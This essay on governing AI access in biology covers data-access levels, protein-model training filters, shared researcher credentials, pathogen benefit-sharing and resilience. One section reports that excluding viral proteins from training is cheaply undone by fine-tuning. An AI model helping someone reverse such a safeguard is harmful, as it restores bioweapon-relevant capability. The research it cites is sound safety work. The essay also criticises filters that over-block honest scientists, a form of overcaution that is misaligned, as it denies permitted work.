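The 100 researchers had backed data controls in general, but Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026) mistakenly reported that they had endorsed the framework itself. Some of them later helped write *Biological data governance in an age of AI* (2026), a *Science* article that builds on the earlier statement. Their involvement does not mean the others approved the five levels.

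At levels 3 and 4, scientists would work in a trusted research environment. They would send their code to a secure computer that holds the data and take away only results that someone has checked. OpenSAFELY in England already works this way with patient records. Bloomfield and colleagues want an independent Pathogen Data Board to write the rules, with guaranteed deadlines and a right of appeal. The rules would also bind privately funded scientists, unlike most earlier American policies on risky research.

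Turner's *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026) raises the worry in its title. The virus's genome alone would have been level 1, so researchers could have had it quickly if they accepted some logging, but measurements of how the virus attaches to human cells would have been level 3 or 4. Bloomfield and colleagues would lift the restrictions for any pathogen that is causing a significant outbreak, which would solve much of the problem. But somebody has to decide when an outbreak is significant, and China had reported only a few dozen cases when scientists published the first genome in January 2020. Vaccine designers also relied on years of earlier research on related coronaviruses, which an outbreak exemption would not have covered.

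### What happens when developers leave out viruses

Some developers had already restricted their own data. Evo 2 is an open model that predicts the effects of DNA mutations and designs new genomes. According to Euronews (2026), its makers excluded pathogens that infect humans and other complex organisms to "preempt the use of Evo for the development of bioweapons". The open version of ESM3, a protein model, left out many viral proteins. Both models did poorly on tasks involving the missing viruses.

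Some members of the Bloomfield team then trained Evo 2 further on viruses that infect people. The model became better at predicting their sequences and at spotting coronavirus variants that escape immunity. But nobody had a version of Evo 2 trained without the exclusion to compare it with, so the researchers could not tell how much of the missing ability they had restored.

*The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, October 2026) reports an experiment from the UK's AI Security Institute. The researchers trained versions of the protein model ESM-2 from scratch, with 8 million to 3 billion parameters, some on all the data and some without viral proteins. In one test, each model ranked mutations by their effect on a protein, and the researchers measured how well its ranking correlated with laboratory results.

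| Gain in correlation from the smallest to the largest model | All data | Without viral proteins |
|---|---|---|
| Viral proteins | 0.196 | 0.071 |
| Other proteins | 0.232 | 0.231 |

Larger filtered models therefore showed only about a third of the usual improvement on viruses, but almost all of it on everything else. This is an excellent safeguard for biologists who don't study viruses, because they lose almost nothing.

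Unfortunately, filtering is also easy to undo. When the researchers trained the filtered models on the missing proteins, the models regained almost all of their lost performance. This took less than $80 of computing, even for the largest model. The institute's summary, *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026), calls filtering "effective and selective, but not necessarily durable". The paper itself says more firmly that filtering is not durable against someone with modest computing power and the relevant data.

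The protection was also uneven. Most of the loss came from retroviruses, the family that includes HIV. In nine tests on the influenza family, the largest filtered model's correlation was only 0.018 lower than the unfiltered model's. ESM-2 is already weak on many viruses, which probably left the filter little to remove, so a better model might lose more. Maiwald and colleagues trained only one model of each kind, and they measured predictions about proteins, not anyone's ability to cause harm.

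Filtering had looked more promising for language models. A researcher quoted by the University of Oxford (2025) said that a model trained without dangerous knowledge had no basis for acquiring it, "even after further training attempts". But Maiwald and colleagues estimate that somebody with a suitable dataset could reverse that safeguard for less than $100. That cost won't stop a serious attacker, although filtering still resisted tampering far better than training a finished model to refuse.

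These results weaken the case for having developers filter training data, but strengthen the case for controlling data at the source. The filtered models regained the missing ability because anyone can download the excluded proteins. Models also needed data from a particular viral family to perform well on it, and did not readily generalise from other families. If the most dangerous new measurements are never made public, an attacker with $80 will not have the data needed to train a model.

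However, the data levels would apply only to new data, so sequences already in public databases would stay there. Bloomfield and colleagues also acknowledge that some models predict from a virus's sequence alone how well it will thrive. If more models learn to do this, controls on laboratory measurements will protect less. The proposal also does little about chatbots that explain methods from published papers.

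Few developers use any safeguard of this kind. Epoch AI's *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models* found documented safeguards for 95% of frontier language models but only 1.4% of other biological AI models. Keeping a specialised model closed may not help for long. *Can AI coding agents rebuild biological AI tools from a paper?* (2026) describes the AI Security Institute's test of whether coding agents can rebuild such tools from limited public information. The institute built the test because success would undermine controls on access, although an agent that rebuilt the program would still need the data.

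Data controls are fairer than topic filters to most scientists, who would never notice the controls. They could also let developers release more models openly, which would help researchers without money or credentials. Virologists, however, would again bear most of the burden. Bloomfield and colleagues want the US Congress to fund a secure platform so that small laboratories can comply. A laboratory in Liberia would need somebody else to pay for a platform, or permission to use the American one.

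### One credential for every company

A virologist who wants verified access must now apply to each company separately, under criteria that the company wrote. A public or international body could instead issue one credential that all companies accept. Nobody has built this for frontier AI, but existing rules and related proposals suggest how it could work:

1. A scientist submits proof of identity, training and purpose, along with a sponsor. The sponsor could be an employer, a national academy or a regional health agency.
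2. The issuing body applies published criteria, decides by a fixed deadline and gives reasons for a refusal.
3. A scientist it turns down can appeal to people who took no part in the decision.
4. Every participating company opens an agreed set of topics to credential holders and keeps monitoring how they use the model.
5. If a company finds misuse, the issuing body can suspend the credential everywhere.

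Sponsorship would help the virologist in Leeds, who has no employer, because a scientific society could vouch for her. The Liberian laboratory would fill in one application instead of several and would know what it had to prove.

The select agent rules show that a government can vet thousands of scientists. But public bodies can be as slow and opaque as companies. Bloomfield and colleagues report that the committees controlling access to human genetic data at the US National Institutes of Health can take months to decide, that scientists have complained of arbitrary decisions, and that appeals are difficult or impossible. The proposal therefore needs the deadlines and appeals listed above.

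A shared credential also changes the effect of mistakes. Suppose three companies vet applicants independently, and each wrongly rejects 20% of honest scientists and wrongly accepts 10% of malicious ones. The table compares them with a single body that makes mistakes at the same rates.

| | Three separate companies | One shared credential |
|---|---|---|
| Honest applicant gets no access anywhere | 0.8% | 20% |
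| Malicious applicant gets access somewhere | 27.1% | 10% |

The shared credential is much better at keeping attackers out, because they get one chance to be approved instead of three, but it is much worse for an honest scientist whose application goes to a careless official. These differences would be smaller in practice, because companies would often make the same mistakes as one another. Even so, a single gatekeeper needs a better appeals process than three competing ones. A thief could also do more with a shared credential, because it opens every company's models.

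Who runs the body matters as much as its procedures. An American agency could have excluded most foreign scientists in June 2026 by adding one line to its criteria. An international body would be harder to capture, but the companies would still have to obey a US government order to ignore its credentials. Several national or regional bodies that recognised one another's decisions could at least give the Liberian laboratory a reviewer who knows local conditions.

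*Voice and Access in AI*, a white paper from the research organisation GovAI, considers the broader needs of countries outside the frontier and compares options ranging from building their own models to supervised use of foreign ones. It recommends stronger regional bodies to give these countries more say in decisions, along with investment in internet connections, data infrastructure and education. It also proposes safety assurance so that the leading AI states can widen access without ignoring their security and commercial concerns. This is a realistic starting point, because the states and companies that hold the models must agree to any scheme. The excluded countries therefore have to persuade them with very little bargaining power.

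Companies would have some reason to accept a shared credential, since it would spare them the cost of vetting and let them share the blame for errors. But they would lose control over who gets access, and OpenAI would lose whatever sales advantage it gets from its own application process. A government may therefore have to require companies to accept the credential.

### Trading samples for vaccines

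Poor countries have had more success when they controlled something that rich countries needed. For decades countries sent influenza viruses to a World Health Organization network free of charge, and manufacturers used them to make vaccines. Indonesia had more deaths from H5N1 bird flu than any other country when it learned that an Australian company was developing a vaccine from an Indonesian strain. Indonesia was unlikely to get enough of it in a pandemic. In early 2007 its health minister, Siti Fadilah Supari, announced that the country had stopped sharing H5N1 samples.

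The refusal was risky for everyone, including Indonesians, because scientists needed recent samples to see whether the virus was becoming more contagious. It also led the WHO's member states to adopt the Pandemic Influenza Preparedness Framework in 2011. Under the framework, countries share influenza viruses that could cause a pandemic. In return, a vaccine maker that receives them signs a contract and chooses at least two commitments from a list, such as donating at least 10% of its pandemic vaccine to the WHO or reserving at least 10% at affordable prices. Companies that use the network also make yearly payments that together equal about half of its running costs.

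Governments are now trying to agree on something similar for other diseases. The World Health Assembly adopted a Pandemic Agreement in May 2025, but it can't take effect until countries settle an annex on sharing pathogens and benefits. *Developing Countries Unite Over Need For Binding Contracts With Pharma* (Cullinan, 2026) reports that in September 2026 developing countries demanded binding contracts with manufacturers, while the European Union opposed them. The EU's negotiator criticised the demand as a "transactional approach". Indonesia, speaking for an alliance of developing countries, replied that there was nothing unusual about wanting to know what each side had promised.

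The African countries favour a "federated model" in which pathogen samples and data would stay with the countries or regions that supplied them (Cullinan, 2026, *Seasoned French Diplomat Returns To Lead Pandemic Annex Talks*). Manufacturers would have to accept a data access agreement and sign a benefit-sharing contract with the WHO before using the samples or data. This is much like structured access to AI models.

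WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (13 November 2026) gave the World Health Assembly in May 2027 as the new target for finishing the talks. Ramakrishnan (2026), in *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations*, quotes a draft that still had not settled how to define a pathogen with pandemic potential or whether the definition should exclude influenza.

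### What an AI exchange could trade

An agreement on AI access would need both scientists and companies to offer something. These exchanges are hypothetical, but each uses things they already have.

| Scientists or countries provide | AI companies provide |
|---|---|
| Virus sequences during an outbreak | Verified access within days for the laboratories that supplied them |
| Checked text and recordings in neglected languages | Subscriptions and computing for universities that work in those languages |
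| Expert tests of filters in their own field | Fewer restrictions for the testers |
| Public papers, biobanks and software for training | A reserved share of computing, allocated by outside scientists |

The last exchange is closest to the influenza framework. If OpenAI had been obliged to give outsiders a tenth of the agent time it used on the Navier–Stokes problem, they could have used 1,000 agents for 88 hours. Mathematicians could have competed for that time as astronomers compete for time on a telescope.

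The main weakness of an AI exchange is that scientists would have little bargaining power. Indonesia could withhold samples that nobody else had, but an AI company can collect published papers from anywhere and has usually trained on them already. The pandemic talks face a milder version of this problem, since manufacturers may be able to get a virus's sequence elsewhere. Pakistan argued in November that availability "somewhere" is not the same as timely, lawful access that everyone can trace. That argument works well for new outbreaks, but it gives scientists little power over papers that a model has already been trained on.

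It is also hard to tell how much a Liberian dataset contributed to one answer from a frontier model, whereas a vaccine comes from a known strain. A flat contribution from every large company would avoid this problem, much as the influenza network collects yearly payments without proving which sample led to which profits.

Reciprocity can also conflict with need. A country with rare viruses or valuable data could negotiate good terms, while a poor country with neither might get nothing. Indonesia's delegate told the same pandemic talks that "no country wants its response to the next pandemics to depend on charity". Someone would still have to provide some minimum access to countries with nothing to trade, even if it is called charity.

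### Broad access and stronger defences

The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan question whether access restrictions should be the main protection. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argued that restrictions meant to keep capable AI from bad actors are hard to enforce, concentrate power and leave society fragile if they fail. They preferred resilience, which means improving society's ability to prevent, absorb and recover from harm, whichever model an attacker uses. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), they and Rishi Bommasani called societal resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks.

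For biology, resilience could mean checks on orders for synthetic DNA, faster detection of outbreaks, better ventilation and vaccine factories that can switch quickly to a new disease. These measures also work against natural epidemics and laboratory accidents, which a filter on Claude does not prevent. In October the UK government announced one such effort in the Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026). Public funding and company commitments of up to £300 million will support using AI to protect Britain from biological threats.

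Resilience also makes restrictions less necessary. If better defences halve the harm from a successful attack, they also halve the harm that any filter could prevent, but the filter hinders honest researchers about as much as before. A government could then reasonably loosen restrictions that it previously had good reason to support.

Time is the main problem, because a company can switch on a filter the day it releases a model, but a vaccine factory takes much longer to build. Kapoor and Narayanan's case is therefore weakest in the months after a new ability appears and strongest once open-weight models have that ability, because restricting it then protects almost nobody.

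Resilience would also protect some people long before others. Britain can pay for a biosecurity laboratory that Liberia probably couldn't afford. If companies opened their models before poor countries had better defences, those countries would gain a useful tool but face more of the danger. A fair version of this proposal would have to fund defences abroad as well as at home.

### How the proposals compare

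| Proposal | Misuse | Openness | Main cost | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrower topic filters | Still block the worst requests to closed models | Most biology opens to everyone | Some risky answers get through | AI companies, unless a regulator sets the topics |
| Toh and Jain's three tiers | Keep frontier models from unvetted users | Public access to frontier models shrinks | Worldwide enforcement | Independent public bodies |
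| Biosecurity data levels | Limit what new biology models can learn | Models can stay open, but some virus data closes | Secure computing and delays for virologists | A Pathogen Data Board |
| Shared credential | Gives attackers one chance to pass instead of several | More honest scientists reach restricted topics | A vetting body, and errors that apply everywhere | A public or international body |
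| Data in exchange for access | Little direct effect | Contributors get guaranteed access | Long negotiations | Governments and companies, by contract |
| Broad access and resilience | Limits the damage instead of blocking the request | The widest access | Years of public spending | Governments for defences, developers for release |

The best combination is narrower filters and a shared credential. Narrower filters would immediately restore everyone's access to ordinary biology, and a company could adopt them within a week. The credential would give scientists a fairer way to reach the dual-use topics that remain restricted, but it would probably take years to negotiate.

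Combining the pandemic annex with the data levels would need more care. The annex is supposed to make countries share new viruses quickly, but the data levels would slow the spread of some of the same information. Before the world recognised an outbreak, a laboratory in Liberia could have to send its measurements abroad under the annex and restrict access to them under the data levels. If the only computer secure enough to hold the measurements were in the United States, the Liberian scientists might then need an American board's approval to study data from their own patients.
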